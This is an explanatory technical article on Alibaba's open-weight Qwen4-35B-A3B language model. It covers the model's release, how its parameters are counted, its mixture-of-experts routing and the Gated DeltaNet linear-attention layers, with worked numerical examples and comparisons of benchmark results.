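# Qwen4-35B-A3B: Alibaba's open-weight model with a million-token context window

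## The December 2026 release and the background to it

Qwen4-35B-A3B is a language model that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released on December 4, 2026. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone may download its weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that a model learns in training) and run it on their own machines. Alibaba's Qwen team had launched Qwen4-Max, the flagship of its fourth generation, less than three weeks earlier, but did not release its weights. The smaller model is therefore the first Qwen4 model that outsiders can run themselves. It accepts text, images and video, answers in text, and has a context window of about a million tokens. A token is the unit that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one, and the context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take into account at once.

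### What Alibaba released

Alibaba posted the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, and on ModelScope, a similar site of its own. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported both postings that day in *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). The licence is Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Faisal (2026) notes in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* that Alibaba did not publish the training data or code.

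oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) lists several formats for the weights. BF16 files store each weight in 16 bits and FP8 files in 8, which halves the space. GGUF and oMLX files are for running the model on a personal computer, though oMLX works only on Apple machines. Programs for servers (vLLM, SGLang) and for single computers (llama.cpp, Ollama, MLX) supported the model from the first day.

The "35B" and "A3B" in the name refer to the language model's size. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), it has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The full download has 57 billion parameters, according to Qwen's Hugging Face page, because it also includes two other components.

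The model answers only in text, but it can write code that draws images. In *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 gave the model a press photograph of a crowded hearing and asked for an animated GIF of the scene. The model could not produce an image file, so it wrote a web page with code that drew and animated a simplified cartoon of the photograph. The layout and the main figures were right, but the details were crude.

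TechNode reports that Alibaba designed the model for local use, coding and long agent tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a search engine or a command line. In training, Alibaba emphasised sustained office work and coding that produces something visible (websites, 3D models, games). It also tried to make the model efficient. 智东西 reports that the Qwen4 models need fewer rounds to finish a task and write shorter reasoning in each round. Users can set the reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. TechNode counts four levels besides "off", while oaoage's summary of Hugging Face's launch post lists three (xhigh, high and low) and gives high as the default in one common software library. TechNode may have counted "off" twice.

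### How such a model works

Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If each word is one token, then after "The train to New York was", a good model gives "late" a fair probability and "purple" almost none. To write text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

The weights acquire their values in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous collection of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next tokens more probable. The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true token. If the true token is "late" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next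 Architecture* (2026) reports a similar average final loss for the Qwen team's 25-billion-parameter test models. Differences of a few thousandths in the loss matter to model designers.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. It learns to do so in later training, called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to good results. Coding and agent skills depend heavily on post-training.

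The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the August 2026 model that previewed Qwen4's design, each vector has 2,560 numbers, according to Alibaba's model card, which Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF* reproduces. The vocabulary has 248,320 entries, and each vector passes through 48 layers in turn. A separate component, the vision encoder, converts images and video into vectors that enter the same sequence as the text. In the card, Alibaba recommends a setting that allows 224,000 video tokens for hour-long videos.

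This stack of layers is a transformer, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each token's vector by itself. (In a mixture-of-experts model such as this one, the many sub-networks take the place of the single feed-forward network.)

Attention works by matching. From the vector $x_i$ of each token, the layer computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices:

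$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query $q_i$ stands for what token $i$ is looking for, the key $k_i$ for what the token offers to others that are looking, and the value $v_i$ for the content that it passes on. The layer compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of all tokens up to and including $i$, and turns the results into shares:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

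Here $d$ is the length of the query vector. The operation on the left is the softmax, which converts any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. The output $o_i$ is the average of the values, each weighted by its share.

In the example, the model has to predict what follows "was". The next word, perhaps "late", "full" or "cancelled", should describe the train rather than New York, although "York" is right next to the verb. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the query of "was" scores 3 against the key of "train", 1 against "York" and 0 against each of the other four tokens, including "was" itself. The exponentials are then about 20.1, 2.7 and four times 1, which add up to 26.8. "Train" gets a share of 75%, "York" 10%, and each of the others just under 4%, so attention adds mostly information about the train to "was". A layer does this several times in parallel, in units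 called heads, which use different matrices and can each pick out different information. The formula by itself doesn't account for word order, so Qwen's models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position.

For this lookup, each head makes $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons on a text of $n$ tokens, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. The example sentence needs 28 comparisons per head. A text of 1,048,576 tokens, which is the exact size of Qwen4-35B-A3B's window according to Faisal, needs about 550 billion.

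Attention also uses memory. No token attends to later ones, so when the model appends "late", the vectors of the six earlier tokens don't change, and neither do their keys and values. The program therefore stores these keys and values in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. It doesn't store queries, because a token's query isn't needed once that token's own output has been computed. The cache saves a great deal of computation, but it grows with every token. Going by the head counts on the model card, each attention layer in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stores 1,024 numbers per token, or about a billion numbers for a million tokens. The Qwen team starts from these two problems, quadratic computation and a growing cache, when it explains its architecture in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*.

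One more piece of the standard design matters for Qwen4. Neither part of a layer replaces a token's vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(x'))$$

"Norm" rescales the vector to a standard size. Attention also draws on the earlier tokens. The running sum is the residual path. The vector for "York" starts out as the vocabulary entry for that word. An early layer may use "New" to add that this is the American city, and a later one may add that it is the destination of a train. The last layer receives the original entry plus everything the layers before it have added. This gives each layer a direct route to the output, without which deep networks are hard to train. The drawback, according to the Qwen team, is that all layers read the same sum, so whatever an early layer added competes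 with everything added later. Qwen4 replaces the single path with four parallel ones.

### From Qwen3-Next to Qwen4

Most of Qwen4's design comes from earlier models, beginning with Qwen3-Next, which NVIDIA's documentation dates to September 11, 2025. Qwen3-Next had 80 billion parameters, with 3 billion active. Its main novelty was to replace attention in three out of four layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of a growing cache. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, these layers are faster and use fewer resources than standard attention but are worse at recall. In the team's experiments, the 3:1 mixture did better than either type alone. Qwen3-Next also introduced multi-token prediction, in which an added module speeds up writing by drafting several coming tokens for the main model to check. Alibaba reported that the pre-trained model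 matched or slightly beat Qwen3-32B, a dense model that uses all its main parameters for every token, with 9.3% of the compute.

Qwen3.5 followed on February 16, 2026. Its first model had 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and Alibaba (2026) presented it as natively multimodal. It kept the mixture of Gated DeltaNet and attention, so its advances over Qwen3-Next were image understanding and size. The model was open but too large for most home computers. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the download was 807 gigabytes (Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*). The same generation included a Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B came after it. 智东西 notes that Alibaba had therefore used the December model's size twice before.

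In August 2026 the line split in two. Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship, scaled up the earlier combination of Gated DeltaNet and ordinary attention to 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active, according to the hosting company Vultr. Alibaba called Qwen3.8 the second-best model in the world but offered no proof, as Constantin (2026) noted later that month in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*.

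The much smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which appeared around August 26, matters more here. It has 125 billion parameters with 6 billion active, and in the model card Alibaba called it an "experimental preview of the architecture that will underpin Qwen4". Three parts of that architecture were new to the main Qwen line:

- Qwen Sparse Attention, which selects a small part of the earlier text and attends only to that, took over in the one layer out of four that had kept ordinary attention.
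- The gated residual widened the residual path to four, with learned gates for reading and writing.
- An n-gram table added 51 billion parameters of stored vectors, which the model looks up by the last two or three tokens ("New York", "to New York") and which can sit outside the fast memory of the processor.

Alibaba published the design ahead of Qwen4 to give developers time to prepare, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the AI industry. The early release also lets outsiders study these parts in a model with a long technical report, which is the source of much of what is known about Qwen4's internals. Flash-Next was still too big for ordinary computers, though. Even a version with roughly one bit per weight took up 72.5 gigabytes when Willison tried it on a small NVIDIA workstation (*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026).

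Qwen4-Max brought sparse attention to Alibaba's flagship model. The company opened a limited preview on November 11 and general access on November 16, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The model kept 2.4 trillion total parameters, but its active parameters fell to 71 billion, consistent with the 25% cut reported in 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026). Unlike the earlier flagships, it is available only as a service, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. But Alibaba said it would release the small and medium-sized models of the series as open weights, one after another.

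Qwen4-35B-A3B is the first of these. It has little over a quarter of Flash-Next's main parameters and half its active ones, but its native window is four times as long. Flash-Next handles 262,144 tokens as trained. For longer texts, users have to switch on YaRN, a method that rescales the position signals in attention. Common software then applies the same rescaling to every text, which can worsen results on short ones. Qwen4-35B-A3B has a native window of a million tokens, so users don't need YaRN for texts up to that length.

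Many developers had been waiting for a successor to Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model that was the previous generation's favourite among people who run models themselves. Some of them called it the king of its size class. 智东西 reports that developers were looking forward to a Qwen4-27B even before Qwen4-Max was out. Alibaba instead led with Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, which has more weights to keep in memory but does far less computation per token. The Qwen team says that more open models are on the way, so a dense one may yet follow.

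## What the numbers in the name count

The memory needed to run the model depends on "35B", the total number of parameters in the main model, because a computer has to store all of them. The computation needed for each token depends on "A3B", the number of active parameters, because the model uses only those to process a given token.

### How a layer picks its experts

Each of the 40 layers in Qwen4-35B-A3B has 256 experts, which are small feed-forward networks with the same shape but different weights. A router picks eight of them for each token, and one more expert, the shared expert, processes every token. *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (박정환, 2026) takes these figures from the model card. This many experts is no longer unusual. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) describes how open models went from a handful per layer to nearly 900.

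The router is a matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector $x$ gives 256 scores, $s = W_r x$. The router keeps the eight highest scores and ignores the rest. If $T$ is the set of the eight chosen experts, the usual way to combine their outputs is:

$$g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in T} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x) + c\, E_{\text{shared}}(x)$$

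$E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is its weight in the sum. The weights come from the same softmax as in attention, applied only to the eight chosen scores, so they add up to one. The number $c$ scales the shared expert's output. In Qwen3-Next, the layer computes a value of $c$ between 0 and 1 for each token. Qwen4 may differ in these details.

In another invented example, a layer has four experts, A to D, and the router picks two for each token. For the token "was" in "The train to New York was", the router gives A a score of 2, B 1, C 0 and D −1, so it picks A and B. The exponentials of their scores are about 7.39 and 2.72, which give A a weight of 0.73 and B 0.27. If A's output is the two-number vector (4, 0) and B's is (0, 2), the weighted sum is about (2.92, 0.54). If the shared expert's output is (1, 1) and $c$ is 0.5, the layer adds (0.5, 0.5) to get (3.42, 1.04). C and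 D aren't run for this token, but the computer still has to store them because the router may pick them for the next one.

Each layer has its own router, which chooses experts separately for each token. There are about 410 trillion ways to pick eight experts out of 256, so a layer can process tokens in many different ways while running only nine experts per token. The experts specialize during training, without anyone assigning them subjects. This can go wrong when an expert receives few tokens, because it then learns little and the router picks it even less. Designers usually counter this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the loss.

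### Where the 57 billion parameters are

The dimensions in the model card allow a rough breakdown of the 35 billion parameters. According to 박정환, each token's vector has 2,048 numbers, and each expert works internally with 512. In earlier Qwen models, each expert has three matrices: two that reduce the vector to the inner width and one that expands it again. If Qwen4's experts have the same form, each has 3 × 2,048 × 512 parameters, or about 3.1 million. The 10,240 routed experts across the 40 layers would then have 32.2 billion parameters in total, and the shared experts would add only 0.1 billion. Experts would therefore make up more than nine-tenths of the main model. The other 2.7 billion or so parameters include the attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, the routers and the vocabulary.

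The 35 billion figure excludes two components, the n-gram table and the multi-token prediction module. The table has 20.5 billion parameters, according to *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026), but the model reads only 16 short rows of it for each token. The prediction module has about 2 billion parameters and runs only when a user turns on drafting.

| Component | Parameters stored | Parameters used for one token |
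|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 32.2 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Shared experts | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Rest of the main model | about 2.7 billion | most of them |
| N-gram table | 20.5 billion | 2,048 |
| Multi-token prediction | about 2 billion | none unless drafting |
| Total | about 57 billion | |

The rounded parts add up to 57.5 billion parameters, slightly more than the 57 billion on Qwen's Hugging Face page. 박정환 reports that the 16-bit weights take up 106 GiB, or about 114 billion bytes, which works out to 56.9 billion parameters at two bytes each. *Qwen 4 (Qwen4-35B-A3B)* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives 56.8 billion. The main model or the drafting module is therefore probably a little smaller than its rounded figure.

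Some published totals are lower. Faisal gets about 56 billion by counting the table and the drafting module together as 20.5 billion, but the table alone is that large. Hugging Face also lists 56 billion for Unsloth's *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF*, a conversion for home computers. That format usually keeps the vision encoder in a separate file, which may explain the difference. Aleinikov mistakenly gives the "raw download" as 35 GB, which is the size of a 4-bit version.

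### Three billion active parameters or 3.8 billion

The model card gives "Number of Parameters: 35B with 3B activated" (quoted in らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 MoEで高速推論*, 2026). However, *Welcome Qwen 4*, Hugging Face's launch post (merve and Yakefu, 2026), puts the active parameters at about 3.8 billion. 박정환 lists both figures without explaining the difference. Faisal and oaoage give only the higher one, also without a breakdown.

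Judging by the model's dimensions, Hugging Face's figure may include everything in the main model except the experts that are idle for a given token. For any one token, 248 of the 256 routed experts in each layer are idle. Over 40 layers, these idle experts have 31.2 billion parameters, which leaves 3.8 billion of the 35 billion. The match could be partly luck, because "35 billion" is rounded and the true remainder could be anywhere between about 3.3 and 4.3 billion.

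Alibaba may have left out parameters that the model stores but barely uses for a given token. The obvious candidate is the input vocabulary matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry, because a token uses only its own row. If the vocabulary has 248,320 entries, as in earlier Qwen models, the matrix has about 0.5 billion parameters. Without them, the count falls to 3.3 billion, which rounds to 3. The vision encoder is another candidate, if the 35 billion parameters include it, because text doesn't pass through it.

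Alibaba may also simply have kept an old label. A Hugging Face discussion, *Architectural Comparison*, reproduces the specifications of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like the new model, both had 40 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and "3B activated".

### What each count predicts

A model with $N$ stored parameters of $b$ bytes each takes up $N \times b$ bytes of memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the main model of Qwen4-35B-A3B needs about 70 GB. Storing the weights with fewer bits reduces this, but the number of active parameters doesn't affect it. Aleinikov warns that people see "A3B", expect the memory needs of a small model and run out of memory.

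Computation depends on the active parameters. When a layer multiplies a vector by a matrix, it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. A token therefore costs about two operations per active parameter:

$$\text{operations per token} \approx 2 \times N_{\text{active}}$$

For Qwen4-35B-A3B, this gives 6 billion operations using the model card's figure and 7.6 billion using Hugging Face's. The estimate leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which take more computation as the text gets longer. It also leaves out the n-gram table, because looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic.

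Two models of the previous generation, the dense Qwen3.8-27B and the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, show how far the counts can diverge.

| | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parameters | 35 billion | 27 billion | 125 billion |
| Memory for these at 16 bits | 70 GB | 54 GB | 250 GB |
| N-gram table at 16 bits | 41 GB | none | 102 GB |
| Active parameters | 3 to 3.8 billion | 27 billion | 6 billion |
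| Operations per token | 6 to 7.6 billion | 54 billion | 12 billion |

The dense model needs the least memory and the most computation. Compared with it, Qwen4-35B-A3B needs 30% more memory for its main parameters, but only between a seventh and a ninth of the operations. Flash-Next needs more than four times the dense model's memory and less than a quarter of its computation. (Its table comes on top here too. The figure in the title of Ziadé (2026), in *180B Parameters, 32GB of RAM*, an article on running such models at home, is close to the sum of the two parts.)

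The number of active parameters also largely determines how fast the model writes for a single user. The processor has to read every active weight from memory for each token, and on most hardware this takes longer than the arithmetic. At 16 bits per weight, it reads 54 GB per token for Qwen3.8-27B and at most about 7.6 GB for Qwen4-35B-A3B.

This second advantage shrinks when a server handles many users at once, though the saving in arithmetic remains. The users' tokens go to different experts, so the processor has to read more of them. If 64 tokens each went to eight experts at random, together they would use about 87% of the experts in a layer. The server then reads most of the model at every step, but it can use each weight for several tokens.

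The active count is only a rough guide to speed, even between models with the same label. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* compares 4-bit versions of the new model and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Qwen4 generated 126.6 tokens per second, 0.73 times Qwen3.6's 173.2, and processed prompts at 0.78 times the older model's speed.

Some of this may come from the parts that Qwen4 adds, such as sparse attention and the four residual paths, and some from a real difference in active parameters. The test also took place the day after the release, when developers had had little time to optimise their software for Qwen4.

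Neither count measures ability. 凤凰网 reports that in Alibaba's own tests, Qwen4-35B-A3B beat the previous generation's popular dense model on 10 of 12 benchmarks, despite doing far less computation per token. Much of a model's ability comes from its training and design, and these two models are from different generations. In the Qwen3.5 generation, which included both sizes, Jetson AI Lab, an NVIDIA site for developers, recommended the 35B-A3B for efficiency and the dense 27B for "maximum accuracy on demanding tasks".

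### Whether it is really a 55B model

Kellogg gets to 55 billion by adding the n-gram table to the main model. This is a better measure of storage than Alibaba's 35 billion, though slightly low, since the drafting module brings the full download to 57 billion. The difference matters most when comparing the model with its predecessors. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has the same size in its name but no such table, and InsiderLLM found that a 4-bit version of it takes up 22 GB, compared with 35 GB for the new model. The higher figure is also a better measure of how much learned material the model contains, because training sets the numbers in the table just as it sets the other weights.

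The figure of 55 billion is a misleading guide to the graphics card someone needs. According to the model card, which InsiderLLM quotes, the table improves quality "without extra compute or accelerator memory overhead" (an accelerator is a processor such as a graphics card). InsiderLLM's measurements largely support this. With the table in the computer's ordinary memory, the rest of the 4-bit version fitted on the 24 GB card. Leaving the table on a solid-state drive and reading rows as needed lowered the speed only from 126.6 to 123.5 tokens per second.

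When InsiderLLM kept the experts in ordinary memory as well, the card needed only 3.5 GiB, but the speed fell to 41.6 tokens per second. Moving the experts slows the model much more than moving the table because each token uses about a billion parameters from the routed experts and only 2,048 from the table, roughly half a million times fewer. At the same number of bits, a parameter in the table takes up as much space as one in an expert but requires almost no processing.

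The figure is also a misleading guide to computation, because a dense model with 55 billion parameters would need about 110 billion operations per token, at least 14 times as many as Qwen4-35B-A3B. The table's 20.5 billion parameters also serve a narrower purpose than the same number would in the main model. Kellogg describes an experiment in which researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model with a similar table and then switched the table off. The model lost much more of its factual recall than of its reading comprehension.

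## Gated DeltaNet: a fixed-size memory of earlier text

Besides its experts, each layer has a part that moves information between tokens. In most of Qwen4's layers this part is Gated DeltaNet, which summarizes the earlier text in a fixed-size matrix, and in the others it is Qwen Sparse Attention. Qwen4-Max has three Gated DeltaNet layers before each sparse-attention layer, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박정환, 2026). In a 40-layer model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, this pattern gives 30 Gated DeltaNet layers and 10 attention layers, the same split that *Architectural Comparison* lists for the two earlier Qwen models of this size.

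### Linear attention

Ordinary attention has to keep the key and value of every earlier token because of the softmax. The softmax applies an exponential to each product of a query and a key, so the program needs all the individual keys whenever a new query arrives. Linear attention leaves out the exponential and the division that turns scores into shares. The output for token $t$ is then a plain weighted sum, which the layer can rearrange:

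$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_t$$

The bracket on the right doesn't contain the query. The layer can therefore build up this sum token by token and discard the individual keys and values. The running sum is the state, $S_t$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Here $k_t^\top$ is the key written as a row instead of a column. If a value has $d_v$ numbers and a key has $d_k$, then $v_t k_t^\top$ is a matrix with $d_v$ rows and $d_k$ columns, and each entry is one number from the value times one number from the key. The state starts as all zeros and stays the same size whether the layer has processed ten tokens or a million.

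*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024), the paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet, notes that linear attention in this plain form predicts text much worse than a transformer does. One likely reason is that it lacks the exponential, which makes a transformer's attention selective. In the earlier example, the exponential turned scores of 3 and 1 into shares of 75% and 10%, while linear attention would weight "train" only three times as heavily as "York". Another likely reason is that linear attention only adds to its sum, so new information never replaces old.

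### The delta rule and the gate

Suppose that a text gives the platforms of several trains. The key for the New York train is (1, 0), and the value is the platform number. Because the value is a single number, the state is just one row of two numbers, which starts at (0, 0). (Keys in real models are much longer lists, but Gated DeltaNet rescales them to length 1, like the keys in this example.)

In the text, the train is first on platform 4. The layer adds 4 × (1, 0), so the state becomes (4, 0), and a query of (1, 0) returns 4. Later in the text, the train moves to platform 9. Plain linear attention adds 9 × (1, 0), so the state becomes (13, 0). The same query now returns 13, the sum of the two platform numbers, instead of 9.

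The delta rule, a learning rule from 1960, fixes this. Before writing, the layer looks up what the state currently returns for the key, which is $S_{t-1}k_t$. It then adds only the difference between the new value and that old one:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, is the writing strength. In this example, the difference is 9 − 4 = 5. With $\beta_t = 1$, the layer adds the full difference, so the state goes from (4, 0) to (9, 0) and the query returns 9. With $\beta_t = 0.5$, it adds half the difference and the query returns 6.5. The layer computes $\beta_t$ from the token's vector, so in training it can learn to write strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

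Yang and colleagues point out that this update is one step of gradient descent on the error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t \rVert^2$. Gradient descent is the method used to train most neural networks, so the state is in effect a small set of weights that the layer keeps training as it processes the text.

The delta rule changes only what the state holds in the direction of one key. When a text moves on to a new subject, a great deal of old content may become irrelevant at once, and clearing it key by key would take many tokens. Gated DeltaNet therefore adds a gate, $\alpha_t$, which shrinks the entire state before each write. The full update and output are:

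$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

- $S_t$ is the state after token $t$, and $S_{t-1}$ the state before it.
- $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the token's key, value and query.
- $\alpha_t$ is the gate, between 0 and 1, which the layer also computes from the token's vector.
- $\beta_t$ is the writing strength.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, so $(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of what the state returns for $k_t$.
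- $o_t$ is the output for token $t$.

When $\alpha_t$ is 1, the update is the delta rule. When it is close to 0, the layer wipes the state and starts again with the current token.

Suppose the next train in the text goes to Boston from platform 2, and its key is (0, 1). With $\alpha_t = 1$ and $\beta_t = 1$, the state goes from (9, 0) to (9, 2), and queries for both trains return the right platform. With $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the state becomes (4.5, 2), and the query for New York returns half of the correct number. Even a constant gate of 0.999 leaves only 37% of an item after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The layer rescales its output afterwards, so an item's strength matters relative to that of newer items, but an item that has faded this far is practically gone.

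### Why the cost stays constant and recall does not

New York and Boston didn't interfere with each other because their keys are at right angles, so their product is zero. Similar keys do interfere. In the earlier state (9, 0), only New York is stored. If the next train goes to Newark from platform 3, with the key (0.8, 0.6), that key returns 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 before the write. The layer corrects by 3 − 7.2 = −4.2 and adds −4.2 × (0.8, 0.6), which gives a state of (5.64, −2.52). Newark now correctly returns 3, but New York returns 5.64 instead of 9.

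In this case the state (9, −7) would have returned both numbers correctly, and the delta rule would approach it if the text repeated the two facts often enough. With three trains, repetition doesn't help, because the Newark key is 0.8 times the New York key plus 0.6 times the Boston key. Whatever the state is, the answer for Newark is therefore 0.8 times the answer for New York plus 0.6 times the answer for Boston. If those two answers are 9 and 2, the answer for Newark has to be 8.4.

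The same holds for longer keys. Among more than $d_k$ keys of $d_k$ numbers each, at least one is a combination of the others, so their answers determine its answer. A single state can therefore store at most $d_k$ arbitrary values exactly. Exceeding this limit causes what Yang and colleagues call "memory collisions".

In practice, recall gets worse gradually as the memory stores more items. If keys of 128 numbers point in random directions, the dot product of two keys is typically about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09, so one unrelated item distorts an answer by about 9% of its own size. In plain linear attention, the distortions from $n$ items add up to roughly $\sqrt{n/128}$, which reaches the size of the correct value at about 128 items. The delta rule reduces these distortions but can't raise the limit.

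Each key in Qwen4's immediate predecessors has 128 numbers, according to Qwen's card for Qwen3.5-4B. That model has 32 value heads and 16 heads for queries and keys, and *Qwen3.5 아키텍처 종합 리뷰* lists the same numbers of heads for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. If Qwen4-35B-A3B keeps these dimensions, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 states of 128 × 128 numbers, or 524,288 numbers. An ordinary attention layer that caches 1,024 numbers per token, as in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reaches that size after 512 tokens. At a million tokens, its cache is about 2,000 times as large as the Gated DeltaNet layer's states.

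The computation per token is constant for the same reason. For each token, the layer scales down the state, looks up the old value, writes the correction and multiplies the state by the query. Each step goes through the half-million numbers once, regardless of how much text came before. With ordinary attention, each new token takes slightly more computation than the last.

With 30 such layers, the model can store far more than 128 items, but the total is still fixed. At 16 bits per number, the states hold about 250 million bits. Once texts are long enough, there are more possible texts than settings of those bits, so some texts must produce the same state, and any query to that state then returns the same result for all of them. This is true of any update rule. Keys start to collide in much shorter texts.

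During training, the update has to process tokens in order, but graphics processors are fast only when they do many calculations at once. Yang and colleagues solved this by extending an existing algorithm for the delta rule. Their version splits the text into chunks, processes the tokens in each chunk together as large matrix multiplications, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. The gate added almost nothing to the training time.

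### Tests on small models

Yang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models of several designs on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. DeltaNet uses the delta rule without a gate, Mamba2 uses a gate without the delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet uses both. In one set of tests, the researchers hid an item in a longer text and asked the model for it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the text was 4,000 tokens long, the same length as the training texts.

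| | Pass-key in repetitive text | Number in essays | Random identifier in essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Mamba2 | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet was nearly perfect on repetitive text, which contains little to clear away, but failed when essays filled up its state. Mamba2 failed to retrieve a third of the pass-keys even from repetitive text, because its gate fades everything at the same rate. Gated DeltaNet did well on both kinds of text, but not when retrieving long random identifiers. Its score for retrieving numbers from essays also fell to 29.6% when the researchers doubled the length to 8,000 tokens.

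Gated DeltaNet was better at predicting text than a transformer of the same size, but worse at recall. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.42, against the transformer's 18.53. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. On six tests of finding information in real documents, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6% and the transformer 37.0%. The gap was widest on FDA, a test of extracting facts from regulatory documents, where Gated DeltaNet scored 23.7% and the transformer 52.2%.

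Two hybrids that added attention layers averaged 39.0% and 40.1%, better than the transformer. Their attention reached back only 2,000 tokens, but the researchers had cut the documents to that length, so these layers could see all the remaining text. The experiment shows that attention layers can make up for Gated DeltaNet's weak recall, but it didn't test this over longer distances.

### Larger hybrids and the 3:1 ratio

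The most careful comparison at a larger scale comes from *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It modifies Gated DeltaNet by giving each part of the key its own gate, so the layer can keep some features of the text while letting others fade quickly (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). If all these gates are equal, the layer is identical to Gated DeltaNet.

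The Moonshot team first looked for the best ratio of linear to attention layers, using small models with 16 layers. *Kimi 线性* (2026), a Chinese translation of the report, gives the perplexities on held-out text as 5.77 with attention only, 5.66 at a ratio of 1:1, 5.65 at 3:1, 5.70 at 7:1 and 5.82 at 15:1. In terms of loss, 3:1 beat attention alone by about 0.02, which is a lot by model designers' standards, but beat 1:1 by less than 0.002, a negligible difference. The reason to choose 3:1 over 1:1 is therefore efficiency, since a 1:1 model has twice as many layers with a growing cache.

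These models processed texts of only about 4,000 tokens, and average perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model can retrieve one particular fact. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared ratios from 3:1 to 24:1, along with purely linear models. At 340 million parameters, the version of Gated DeltaNet that did best on ordinary language tests had no attention layers, so such tests evidently can't settle the ratio. Recall is more informative, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that it becomes adequate at roughly 3:1.

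*What Broke & Why* also argues that three teams, Moonshot, Qwen and the makers of OLMo Hybrid, arrived at 3:1 independently. But Qwen3-Next had already used the ratio and Moonshot's report cites that model, so the agreement is weaker evidence for 3:1 than it seems. The Zamba2 models use a different ratio, with about five linear layers for each one that includes attention, based on the layer counts in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). A 3:1 ratio looks like a reasonable choice within a fairly wide range of good ones.

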